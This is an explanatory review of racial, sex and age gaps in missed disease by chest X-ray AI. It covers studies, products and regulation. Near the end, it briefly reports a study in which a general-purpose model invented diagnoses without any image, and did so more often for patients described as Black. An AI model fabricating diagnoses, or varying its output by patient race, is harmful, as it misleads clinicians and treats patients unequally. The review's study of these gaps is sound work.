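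These results appear to conflict with a claim in the 2026 paper by Sutariya and Petersen on image preparation, that racial disparities tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and the distribution of diseases. The claim rests on the resampling by Glocker and colleagues, which removed most of the gap in underdiagnosis but left a gap in sensitivity for fluid around the lungs. Glocker and colleagues also matched patients by disease, which Lotfinia and colleagues did not. An image without pneumonia can still show fluid or a collapsed lung, and a group with more of these illnesses will have more false alarms for pneumonia. Age and view therefore do not explain the racial difference, but the mix of diseases could still explain it in some of the 88 models.

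### Pretraining on balanced data

Lotfinia and colleagues also pretrained 22 encoders of their own, some on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category. Balancing did not reduce the racial difference in false alarms, which was significant in 75 of the 78 models built on balanced encoders and 146 of the 156 built on ordinary ones. The median difference was 9.6 per 100 images with balanced encoders and 8.9 with ordinary ones. Deleting words for race, sex and age from the reports used in pretraining made no significant difference either.

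The most telling comparison is with an untrained encoder with random weights. All 13 of its models had a significant difference, with a median of 9.3, so the pretraining data cannot have caused these differences. In every case, however, the researchers trained the final classifier on the ordinary, unbalanced data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about balancing the data throughout training, which Zhang and colleagues did with some benefit to AUC. The balanced set was also smaller, with about 28,000 X-rays compared with 180,300.

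One choice that did have some effect was training the encoder to match X-rays to their reports. Where these encoders differed significantly from the others, they usually had smaller racial differences in false alarms. They also ranked patients better. The racial difference in false alarms was still significant in 125 of their 130 models.

### Counting patients instead of images

Many patients in these collections have several X-rays, which tend to resemble each other. A test that treats each image as independent will therefore find significant differences too often. To measure this, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race among the patients, so that any remaining difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test should then give a significant result about 5% of the time. When comparing false alarm rates between groups, the test that treated images as independent did so 52% of the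 time, while the test that resampled whole patients did so 5.2% of the time. For AUC, the figures were 13.3% and 6.2%.

This casts doubt on small differences in older studies, but the main finding of the 2021 study still holds. Lotfinia and colleagues took from that study a 12.2-point difference in underdiagnosis between groups defined by race and sex in MIMIC-CXR. They calculated that chance would produce a difference of 1.7 points if every image were independent, or 3.6 points after correcting for repeat images. (The rates in the 2020 preprint span 34 points, so the two sets of figures do not describe quite the same groups or models.) Across nine published studies of several kinds of medical image, 36 of 49 differences in error rates were significant even by the simpler calculation, but at most 1 of 34 differences in AUC was.

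The meval software also corrects for the number of subgroups tested and avoids measures such as F1 that change with disease prevalence. Its method for testing combined groups is less helpful. Sutariya and Petersen compare young women, for example, with patients who are neither young nor female, which reduces the number of tests but cannot show whether age or sex is responsible for a difference.

### New thresholds for rare findings

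Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining thresholds before retraining, but they did not try a threshold remedy. In July 2026, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues tried one in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* for findings that are rare in the training data. They kept one threshold per finding for all patients. They chose the threshold that detected the most disease in whichever group was worst served, provided at least 5% of the positive calls were correct, rather than the threshold that maximised F1.

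In MIMIC-CXR, this cut the share of missed rare findings from 86.6% to 74.1% without changing the model's scores, but positive calls for these findings rose from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies. Under a stricter rule that required 10% of the calls to be correct, the model missed 81.1% and made 7.1 calls per 100. There are about 3.7 true rare findings per 100 studies. The looser rule therefore made roughly 28 extra calls for each extra finding it caught, and the stricter one made only 3 or 4. The F1 thresholds were evidently a poor choice even for someone who cares mainly about workload.

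Retraining changed the share of missed findings much less. Pham and colleagues compared five training methods using F1 thresholds, and that share stayed between 85.1% and 88.8%. GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst-served group, had the highest share.

| Missed rare findings in MIMIC-CXR | F1 thresholds | New thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Worst-served sex | 91.2% | 79.5% |
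| Worst-served age group | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Worst-served racial group | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Worst-served insurance group | 90.2% | 81.9% |

The worst-served groups all gained, but for race the average gained about twice as much, so the gap between the average and the worst-served group grew from 8 to 14 points. This is the reverse of levelling down, and most people would presumably prefer it to the old thresholds. But the model still misses 88% of rare findings in one racial group, so it is not fit to triage patients for them. Pham and colleagues present the method as a way to audit models, not as a finished remedy. They saw larger gains in the Vietnamese dataset VinDr-CXR, but its test set had only 56 rare findings.

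### The objections to group thresholds

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered setting a separate threshold for each group and listed several reasons against it. Later results strengthen some of those reasons and weaken others.

The first objection is that small groups have too few patients to set a threshold reliably. For Native American women, the sampling error estimated earlier was about 11 points either way, so trying to correct a 6-point gap could easily widen it. For Black women, the error was only a few points. The objection is therefore decisive for the smallest groups but weak for the larger ones, which suffer much of the known harm.

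Each added attribute also multiplies the number of thresholds. Two sexes, five age bands, six racial groups and three types of insurance make 180 combinations. A developer could instead start from one threshold and estimate a separate adjustment for each sex, age band and so on, which takes 13 numbers. But this assumes the adjustments add up, and the opposite results for Hispanic women and Hispanic men in the 2020 models show that they may not.

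Race and ethnicity have no clear boundaries, and people may describe themselves differently as they grow older or their circumstances change. If each group has its own threshold, a classifier could label the same X-ray "ill" at one visit and "no finding" at another because the patient's recorded race or ethnicity had changed. Age and X-ray view do not have this problem.

Apart from the legal question of using race, a hospital must also know the patient's group when the model runs. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain that the MIMIC-CXR images without a recorded race belong to patients who were admitted only to the emergency department. These are the patients triage is meant for. Hospitals could ask them their race, but waiting for the answer to be recorded is poorly suited to an emergency.

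Their most technical objection is that ROC curves that do not cross would force a hospital to worsen the results for one group on purpose. For race this now looks like a minor problem, because the curves that Sutariya and Petersen plotted for Black and white patients nearly coincide and the AUCs of the other models are at least not far apart. For age it is serious. If a model separated healthy from ill patients only half as well in one group as in group A, its AUC there would be 0.76 instead of 0.92. A separate threshold could still bring that group's underdiagnosis rate to 6.7%, the same as in A, but the model would then flag 69% of the healthy patients in that group, against 31% in A. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn of this side effect.

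Errors in the labels may be a larger problem than any of these objections. A developer can only equalise underdiagnosis rates measured against the doctors' reports, which omit any disease the doctors missed. In an earlier example, a model that copied the doctors' misses and added its own had an apparent underdiagnosis rate of 12.5% and a true rate of 30%. If a second group had accurate labels and a rate of 12.5%, the two groups would look equal and the developer would leave the thresholds unchanged.

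## From 2023: tests on large pretrained models and comparison with radiologists

Label errors might do less harm to a model trained on far more patients, or without disease labels. Researchers have since built both kinds of model, and several teams have tested whether the gaps between groups persist in them.

### Classifiers built on a frozen model

The 2021 classifiers were pretrained only on everyday photographs before being trained on disease labels. A foundation model is first trained much more broadly, often on hundreds of thousands of X-rays from several places. Developers can then freeze it and train only a small classifier on its features, which takes far fewer labelled images. A tuberculosis classifier built on a Google foundation model reached an AUC of 0.95 after training on 45 chest X-rays.

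Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested that model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in September 2023. Google pretrained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 from India and the rest from the United States. The model learned to separate normal from abnormal images using labels that software had extracted from reports, so it could still have learned errors in those labels.

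The team used 127,118 CheXpert X-rays from 42,884 patients. They trained three small classifiers on the frozen model's features and compared them with a DenseNet-121 trained in full on the same X-rays. They matched the racial groups by resampling the test set, as in their earlier experiment on the underdiagnosis gap. Their main measure was Youden's J, the share of positive images a model flags minus the share of negative images it flags. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to wrongly flag 20% of negative images overall.

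With the foundation model, J for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups. For fluid around the lungs, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. The DenseNet had much smaller gaps and did better overall.

These are relative drops, so if the average J were 0.60, a drop of 11% would be less than 7 points. J also combines missed disease with false alarms, and it can differ between groups even when a model ranks the patients in each group equally well, as in the invented groups A and B, where it is 0.62 and 0.68. But the foundation model also had larger gaps in AUC than the DenseNet, so the shared threshold can't be the whole explanation.

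The comparison doesn't show that broad pretraining caused the gaps. The DenseNet had adapted all its weights to Stanford's X-rays, while the foundation model stayed frozen because Google gave outsiders access only to its features. The researchers suggest that the predominance of Indian patients may also have contributed to the racial gap. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), Glocker concluded that a large dataset does not by itself make a model better or fairer, and the results do support that narrower claim.

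The choice of classifier also affects the results. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-CXR to train three kinds of classifier on top of Rad-DINO, a public foundation model.

| Classifier | AUC for "no finding" | AUC for recognising Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 0.812 | 0.893 |
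| Small neural network | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Attention over several layers of Rad-DINO | 0.840 | 0.946 |

The most accurate classifier encoded race most strongly, but its AUC gaps between groups were larger for some diseases and smaller for others. A version that used only Rad-DINO's early layers encoded race less strongly (0.880) and had some of the largest gaps. These results seem to conflict with the 2024 retraining experiments, in which stronger encoding was associated with larger gaps, but those experiments measured missed disease at a threshold. Gupta and colleagues measured only AUC, which would not have revealed the unequal error rates that Lotfinia and colleagues found in nine public encoders.

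### Diagnosis by comparing an image with a sentence

A vision-language model can diagnose a disease without having trained on labels for it. CheXzero, the main model that Yang and colleagues tested in 2025, consists of one network for images and another for text. Its developers trained it on MIMIC-CXR so that the features of each X-ray would resemble those of its own report more than those of other reports. To look for pneumonia, a user compares the X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" ($t_+$) and "The patient has no pneumonia" ($t_-$). If $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between the features of image $x$ and of a sentence, the score is

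$$S=\frac{e^{\text{sim}(x,t_+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(x,t_+)}+e^{\text{sim}(x,t_-)}}$$

This score is not a calibrated probability, and choosing a threshold still requires labelled images. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised J on validation data.

They suggest that such models should in theory inherit less bias from human labelling. This kind of training does avoid errors made by the report labeller, but it doesn't help with disease that the radiologist overlooked, because the model learns to match the image with a report that doesn't mention it.

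### Which patients CheXzero missed

Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, the Spanish collection PadChest and the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR. In MIMIC-CXR, it underdiagnosed the groups already mentioned (women, younger adults and Black patients) more often than others, with still higher rates for some combinations, such as Black women. **Ill women aged 18 to 40 fared worse than ill women over 80, by about 20 percentage points.**

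The groups were large, with 25,350 images of the younger women and 29,209 of the older ones, so chance can't explain the gap. (These numbers seem to cover the whole collection, including X-rays on which CheXzero had trained.)

Prevalence could explain this gap. Zhang and colleagues report that 63% of MIMIC-CXR images from patients aged 18 to 40 are labelled "no finding", compared with 23% of those from patients over 80. Suppose a model used age accurately, gave calibrated scores, and detected disease equally well at all ages, with the same curves as in the earlier prevalence example. The threshold that maximises J for calibrated scores is the overall share of "no finding", here about 40%. The model would then miss 30% of the ill younger patients and 8% of the ill older ones, a gap of 22 percentage points. CheXzero may not work this way, but its features predict whether a patient is aged 18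 to 40 with an AUC of 0.94. A gap of this size is therefore not evidence that disease is harder to see in young women, or that doctors overlook it more often in them.

CheXzero's features, however, gave an AUC of only 0.78 for recognising Black patients. A network trained on everyday photographs did equally well in the earlier frozen-network test on CheXpert. Yang and colleagues suggest that encoding demographic information may drive the underdiagnosis, but the AUC of 0.78 is weak evidence for this in the case of race.

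Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on PadChest, which has labels for many more findings. They selected 48 findings that appeared in more than 100 images and that CheXzero detected with an AUC of at least 0.7. The share of cases the model missed differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of these findings, and between the youngest and oldest adults by more than 20 percentage points for 45.

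The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. The published interval is 22.5 to 26.0, but only 102 images showed this finding. If they were split evenly between men and women, sampling error alone would be about 17 points either way. The gap is also likely to be an overestimate because it is the largest of 48. Chance is a less likely explanation for the age gaps, because so many findings had large ones.

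Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero, which was trained without labels, with a conventional DenseNet. CheXzero still had gaps, but they were not consistently larger than the DenseNet's. On "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, the two had similar AUCs (0.85 and 0.84), and CheXzero had smaller gaps. On the other four collections, the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps.

### Are radiologists less biased on the same X-rays?

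Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with radiologists on 666 images from the CheXpert test set. They reused readings that Irvin and colleagues had collected from eight radiologists for 500 patients. They treated the majority vote of five as the ground truth and compared CheXzero with the other three. CheXzero ranked patients well, with AUCs of 0.917 for a widened middle chest, 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity.

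The rate of missed disease nevertheless varied more between demographic groups for CheXzero than for the average of the three radiologists. This held for all three findings and for comparisons by sex, age, and race, as well as between Black women and white men. CheXzero's gaps were also larger on VinDr-CXR. In a 2024 preprint, Yang and colleagues added that the radiologists also showed biases.

The comparison is fair in some respects. The radiologists and the model judged the same images, and the reference labels came from people who had looked at those images, rather than being extracted from reports by software. The three radiologists being tested did not help set those labels.

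The reference labels may still favour the radiologists being tested, because those labels came from other radiologists. A radiologist who shares the majority's oversights will appear right, like the model that copied the doctors in the earlier example. The radiologists who voted on the labels also often disagreed. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* gives figures for collapsed lung tissue, which the 2026 paper took from the same test set: all five radiologists agreed that it was present in 32 cases and absent in 200, and at least one disagreed in the other 268.

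The size of the gap also depends on where the threshold is set. Each radiologist decided how cautious to be, while Yang and colleagues set CheXzero's threshold by J. A more cautious reader misses less disease in every group and will usually have smaller gaps. In groups A and B, raising the shared threshold for "no finding" from 1.5 to 2.5 would shrink the underdiagnosis gap from 9 points to less than 2 without any change to the model. A better comparison would use a threshold at which the model raised as many false alarms as the radiologists.

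The racial comparison rests on very few patients. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert, so about 36 of the 666 images would show Black patients, perhaps 15 of them women. Only those with the disease count towards the rate of missed disease. Yet the paper reports a P value of about $10^{-206}$ for the comparison of Black women with white men, which is stronger evidence than so few patients can provide. The team probably ran the test on resamples of the images, as seems to have happened with the P value for DANN.

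Even a perfect version of this test would provide little evidence about bias in the clinic. The radiologists worked from images and probably could not tell the patients' race. Yang and colleagues asked three other radiologists to judge race, sex and age from X-rays. They did barely better than chance on race, fairly well on sex, and somewhere in between on age. These three made no diagnoses, so their results are not part of the comparison of missed disease. A doctor who meets the patient or reads the chart knows far more, and may treat patients differently because of it.

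The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that CheXzero had larger gaps than three radiologists at the thresholds used, especially for sex and age. It does not show how much larger the gaps were, or that doctors' diagnoses in ordinary practice are less biased than the model's.

### Models that write whole reports

Some newer models write a radiology report instead of giving a score for each disease. They have no threshold to adjust, and researchers usually judge them by how closely their text matches the radiologist's.

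The choice of measure can reverse the result. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested R2Gen, a model that writes reports from X-rays, and another model that summarises written reports, both on MIMIC-CXR. Results measured by word overlap were better for women, younger patients and Black patients. The researchers also ran a report labeller on the generated and original texts and compared the diseases it found in each. By that measure, women, older patients and white patients did better in 15 of 18 comparisons.

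Part of the reason is that word overlap tends to be lower for longer original reports, while the disease score tends to be higher for reports that list more diseases. Both correlations are weak (−0.21 and 0.26), but they show how a group's mix of illnesses can affect its score. Chen and colleagues also blame a shortage of older patients in the data, but they count more patients aged 65 or over (55,902) than under 65 (46,336).

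*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compared several report-writing models on MIMIC-CXR and introduced one trained to encode less about age, sex and race. The table uses GREEN, a score out of 100 based on the clinically significant errors a language model finds. The gaps are between the best- and worst-served groups.

| Model | Overall score | Gap by race | Gap by age | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
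| LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 22.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

Qwen's small gaps don't make it a better choice, because its reports were poor for every group. FairLLaVA had smaller gaps by age and sex than LLaVA-Rad, but a larger gap by race. On another measure, which compares the findings and their locations, all three gaps were smaller than LLaVA-Rad's. The racial gaps are uncertain because some groups were very small. One analysis of the test set included only 51 Hispanic and 77 Asian cases.

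Reports for Black patients almost always scored best, and those for white patients never did. This doesn't contradict the 2021 finding, because GREEN does not separate missed disease from other errors. Bhosale and colleagues came closer to measuring missed disease when they counted how often FairLLaVA's reports mentioned fluid around the lungs, a common finding. It appeared in 87% of the model's reports for Black patients and 82% of the original reports. For white patients, the figures were 81% and 78%. The model evidently did not mention the finding too rarely in either group, but false alarms could have offset missed cases in these totals.

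*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) reports no significant differences by sex, age or race for another model, UniRG-CXR, and concludes that it performs equitably. The data don't justify that conclusion. White women scored 1.13 and non-white women 0.92 on a quality score that averaged about 1. A difference that large could matter to patients, and the test set may just have been too small for it to reach significance. The comparison also put all non-white patients in one group, which could hide differences between them.

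### General-purpose models

General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude can also examine X-rays. Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, tested three of them in March and April 2026. For each of three findings, they chose 1,500 CheXpert images, with equal numbers of men and women with and without the finding. They matched the sexes roughly by age and did not tell the models the patient's sex. Each model had to answer "present" or "absent" and state its confidence.

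| Finding | Model | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | GPT-5.4 | 30.4% | 28.3% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Enlarged heart | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.1% | 63.5% | 25.3% | 28.5% |
| Enlarged heart | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 91.7% | 50.7% | 59.5% |
| Fluid in the lungs | GPT-5.4 | 5.3% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Fluid in the lungs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.3% | 86.9% | 50.1% | 57.6% |
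| Fluid in the lungs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 97.9% | 73.6% | 78.1% |
| Fluid around the lungs | GPT-5.4 | 40.8% | 44.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Fluid around the lungs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 39.5% | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| Fluid around the lungs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% | 69.1% | 19.5% | 19.7% |

Results differed far more between models than between the sexes. GPT-5.4 missed about 96% of cases of fluid in the lungs, although it ranked patients by their likelihood of having it better than the other models did, with an AUC of 0.836. It reported disease far too rarely, and a lower threshold on its stated confidence would have caught more cases.

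Haupt and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity between men and women. But for several combinations of model and finding, the uncertainty in sensitivity was about 7 points either way, enough to hide a gap of a few points like the one between the sexes in the 2020 models. The only clear differences were in false alarms. Gemini wrongly reported an enlarged heart more often in women than in men, and Claude did the same with fluid in the lungs. With 27 comparisons between the sexes, one or two significant results could easily be due to chance. Haupt and colleagues did not compare racial groups or test the label "no finding".

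What a user writes about the patient can also affect these models' answers. *Hearsay* (2026) asked models for diagnoses without supplying an image. On the chest X-ray questions, GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in 64% of cases if the text described the patient as Black, 55% if white and 34% if brown. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually declined to give one. Inventing a disease is the opposite of underdiagnosis, and the effect could differ when the model is given an X-ray. With CheXzero, for example, Yang and colleagues found that adding demographic details to the sentences narrowed some gaps for "no finding" and lung opacity, but not for pneumonia.

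## Products in clinical use and what regulators require

The 2021 study tested research models. The commercial products that hospitals buy can differ from those models in their training labels, patients and thresholds, so their error rates may be quite different. Few studies of commercial chest X-ray software compare how often it misses disease in different groups of patients, and hardly any compare this by race.

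### Sorting the queue and clearing patients without a radiologist

When a classifier misses disease, the harm is greatest if the error delays or replaces a radiologist's reading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised several products that could cause such a delay. It cleared one of them, CXRDetectAI, in July 2026 (FDA, 2026). The software checks adult chest X-rays for pneumothorax and fluid around the lungs, and marks each one "critical" or "routine" so that radiologists can read the critical ones first. Its maker does not intend it for ruling out disease, and it removes no X-ray from the queue, but a patient whose pneumothorax it missed could still wait longer than without the software. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage does the same, and the FDA also lists qXR-PTX-PE as triage software for chest X-rays.

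Products that only assist a radiologist carry less of this risk. DeepHealth received FDA clearance in September 2026 for foundation-model software that marks suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). According to the same outlet's *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), Aidoc's program for drafting whole reports has received that designation, which can speed up FDA's review but is not permission to sell the program.

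Reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist is riskier, because the image may never be looked at again. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced that ChestLink, which does this for chest X-rays, had received the CE mark needed for sale in the European Union. In September 2026, Vara's breast-screening software gained European certification to report normal examinations by itself in 32 countries, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

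*AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes one such tool, tested in a Danish study of 1,529 chest X-rays. The tool processes the frontal and side views, but not the patient's earlier X-rays, and can write a report only if it classes the image as "high confidence normal". It could have reported 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays. A less cautious threshold saves more work. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* estimates that software could set aside half of all normal X-rays and spare radiologists 15% of their chest X-ray reporting.

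RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a commercial tool that made critical misses no more often than radiologists did. The researchers used it off-label, for a purpose its authorisation did not cover. The comparison with radiologists is an average over all patients, which can hide a gap between groups.

A very cautious threshold makes such a gap smaller in percentage points but can make it larger as a ratio. In the invented groups A and B, a shared threshold of 3 for "no finding" would cut the underdiagnosis rates to 0.1% and 0.6%, but the rate in B would rise from about twice the rate in A to more than four times. A study would need roughly 2,500 ill patients from each group to have a good chance of detecting this difference.

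### How often studies of products give results by group

In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, published in June 2026, Walston, Takita and colleagues collected 545 peer-reviewed studies of 252 radiology products from 142 manufacturers. They checked whether each study reported the number of patients and the product's performance by sex, age or race. News reports about the paper in September 2026 called demographic reporting for medical AI inadequate.

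| | Studies |
|---|---|
| All studies | 545 |
| Numbers of patients by sex, age or race | 392 |
| Performance by group, with the number of patients | 77 |
| Performance by race or ethnicity, with the number of patients | 8 |
| Chest X-ray studies | 79 |
| Chest X-ray studies with performance by any group | 24 |

Only two of the chest X-ray studies with group results compared races, one with 2,075 patients and the other with 20,944, according to the supplement by Walston and colleagues. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to report results by group. The funding result is imprecise, since the data are also consistent with odds half as high or nearly twice as high. One author selected all the studies and may have missed some, but probably not enough to change the overall findings.

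Walston and colleagues also calculated how much an overall figure could conceal. Suppose that a product has overall sensitivity $S$ and that a group supplies a share $x$ of the patients with the disease. If every missed case came from that group, its sensitivity would be

$$S_{\min}=1-\frac{1-S}{x}$$

With an overall sensitivity of 95%, a group that supplied 9.8% of the cases, the typical share of Black patients in the studies that recorded race, could have a sensitivity of only 49%. This is a worst case, and no real product is likely to concentrate all its errors in one group. (Walston and colleagues use the group's share of all patients for $x$, which is right only if the disease is equally common in every group.)

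Official documents in Japan are no more detailed. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the approved products it examined. It found figures by scanner manufacturer for three products. One of these, a lung-nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on one manufacturer's scanners and 69% on another's.

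Several of the existing studies are too small or too uniform to settle the question. Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)*, ran software from the Indian company Qure.ai on 2,407 X-rays from India and the United States and found no significant difference by sex or age group. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* tested how well a product from the same company separated normal from abnormal X-rays at an English hospital trust. Of the 472 patients whose ethnicity was known, 437 were white. About 12% of all the X-rays were abnormal, so the other 35 patients would have included around four with an abnormal X-ray, too few to calculate a meaningful underdiagnosis rate.

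There is evidence from mammography that authorisation does not prevent such gaps, although it concerns false alarms rather than missed cancers. RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024) reports that false positives from an FDA-approved program varied with the patient's race and age in nearly 5,000 screening mammograms.

### Separate thresholds in a Ugandan screening programme

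The most informative study of a product is *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025), which used Qure.ai's qXR to screen 52,835 people in Uganda for tuberculosis, whether or not they had symptoms. The software gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 1. For most of the study, the team asked everyone with a score of at least 0.1 to provide sputum, which a laboratory tested for the bacterium. The reference diagnosis therefore did not depend on a doctor's reading of the X-ray, so the main objection to the labels in the American collections does not apply.

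People with the same score had different chances of a positive test depending on their group. The table shows the scores at which an estimated 1% and 2% of people in each group tested positive.

| | Men 15–39 | Men 40 and over | Women 15–39 | Women 40 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% positive | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 2% positive | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.89 |

Tuberculosis was about four times as common in the men as in the women. It was about equally common in younger and older people, but the older people had many more abnormal X-rays, presumably because of other lung disease. An older woman therefore had the same risk of tuberculosis as a young man only if her score was much higher.

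Sung and colleagues compared the 2% thresholds with a single threshold of 0.65, chosen to cause the same number of needless sputum tests. Sensitivity was 76.9% with separate thresholds and 75.0% with the single one, a difference of about 2 more cases found for every 100 people with tuberculosis. The evidence for this small gain is weak because the p-value was 0.046, several variants of the analysis gave no significant difference, and the team tested the thresholds on the same people it used to choose them.

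The separate thresholds also work against equal rates of missed disease. Older women with tuberculosis who score between 0.65 and 0.89 would go untested so the programme could test more people in the other three groups. This approach follows Corbett-Davies and Goel's principle of treating people with the same risk alike, and it finds slightly more disease in total.

### What US regulators ask for

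The FDA clears most imaging software through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. CXRDetectAI's maker compared it with Lunit's triage product. On 839 X-rays, CXRDetectAI detected 96.4% of cases of fluid around the lungs and 97.4% of pneumothoraces, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for Lunit's product on different images. If the older device detected disease less often in some groups of patients, a new one could do the same and still look equivalent on these overall figures.

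The manufacturer's summary breaks down the test set by sex and age, and reports that 162 of the 247 cases of fluid were small, which makes the test harder. But the sensitivities imply that the software missed only about nine cases of fluid and five pneumothoraces. In a racial group with 30 of the fluid cases, one miss would give a sensitivity of 97% and three would give 90%, so how well the software appeared to work for that group would depend largely on chance.

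The federal regulation for this kind of triage software requires enough test cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. Its examples are subgroups defined by associated diseases, confounders and how the image was taken, but not by sex or race. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommended reporting results by sex, age, race and ethnicity. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can satisfy the agency in other ways.

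The 2021 models most often missed disease in the youngest patients. CXRDetectAI is authorised only for adults, but nearly 60% of the official statements of use for AI devices do not specify the patient's age, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026). Trials could supply some of the missing evidence, but only three of the 1,059 radiology devices that FDA had cleared by December 2025 had a registered prospective trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

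Hospitals are subject to a different law, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that extends the ban to "patient care decision support tools", including AI. Under the rule as issued, hospitals had to start making reasonable efforts by May 2025 to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

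Most chest X-ray classifiers receive only the image, so the rule's duty to identify tools that use protected traits as inputs seems not to apply to them, even though a network can recognise race and sex from that image. The general ban on discrimination still covers them. Setting a separate threshold for each race would make race an input and bring the tool under the duty. The rule did not prohibit this outright, but the department's commentary treated race as far more suspect than age, which more often has a clinical justification. A hospital that wanted to narrow a racial gap would therefore take less legal risk with Lotter's thresholds for each X-ray view, which use none of the protected traits. Administrations can rewrite such rules, so hospitals need to check the current text.

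### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that must be assessed by an outside body, as diagnostic software generally must. Makers of such systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how well the system performs for specific groups of people. The Act also lets makers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions if they cannot otherwise detect and correct a bias. This could help because European hospitals often do not record race.

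As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed leaving medical devices mainly to the EU's separate device law. Makers therefore need to check the current text for both the date and the duties. Walston and colleagues point out that a CE mark or an FDA clearance shows that a product performs adequately for its intended use, but not that it works equally well for particular groups.

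In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues asked for checks for unequal underdiagnosis both before approval and after deployment. The US and European texts call for results or data by group, which is a step in that direction, but none limits how large the gap in missed disease between groups may be.

### What a hospital can check

The 2024 retraining experiments showed that a gap can appear at a new hospital even if the maker found none. Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers behind the experiments, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own data. His advice appears in an MIT news release that Lab Manager reprinted as *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased*.

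Such a check has to start with the threshold in use. In Uganda, the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5 gave an estimated sensitivity of 79.1% and specificity of 94.8%, while a threshold of 0.1 gave 89.9% and 83.6%. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products on 774 South Africans and found that suitable thresholds varied notably between products and between versions of the same product. A hospital should therefore record the version as well as the threshold, and repeat the check after an update. Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial program on 477 German patients and argue in *Doctor's Orders* that radiologists should consider adjusting such software to their own needs.

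The hospital also needs to know who was actually ill, ideally from something other than the original report. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* compared a product's output with CT scans of the same 940 patients, taken within two days where the disease could change quickly. CT scans reveal disease that a radiologist missed on the X-ray, but patients who get them tend to be more seriously ill than those who don't. Alternatively, a second radiologist who cannot see the software's output could read a random sample of the X-rays.

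That sample must include patients whom the software cleared. The Ugandan team did not test people who scored below 0.1, and assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. If the true share were 0.3%, sensitivity at the recommended threshold would be 65.6% instead of 79.1%. A hospital that followed up only flagged patients could not tell which figure was right.

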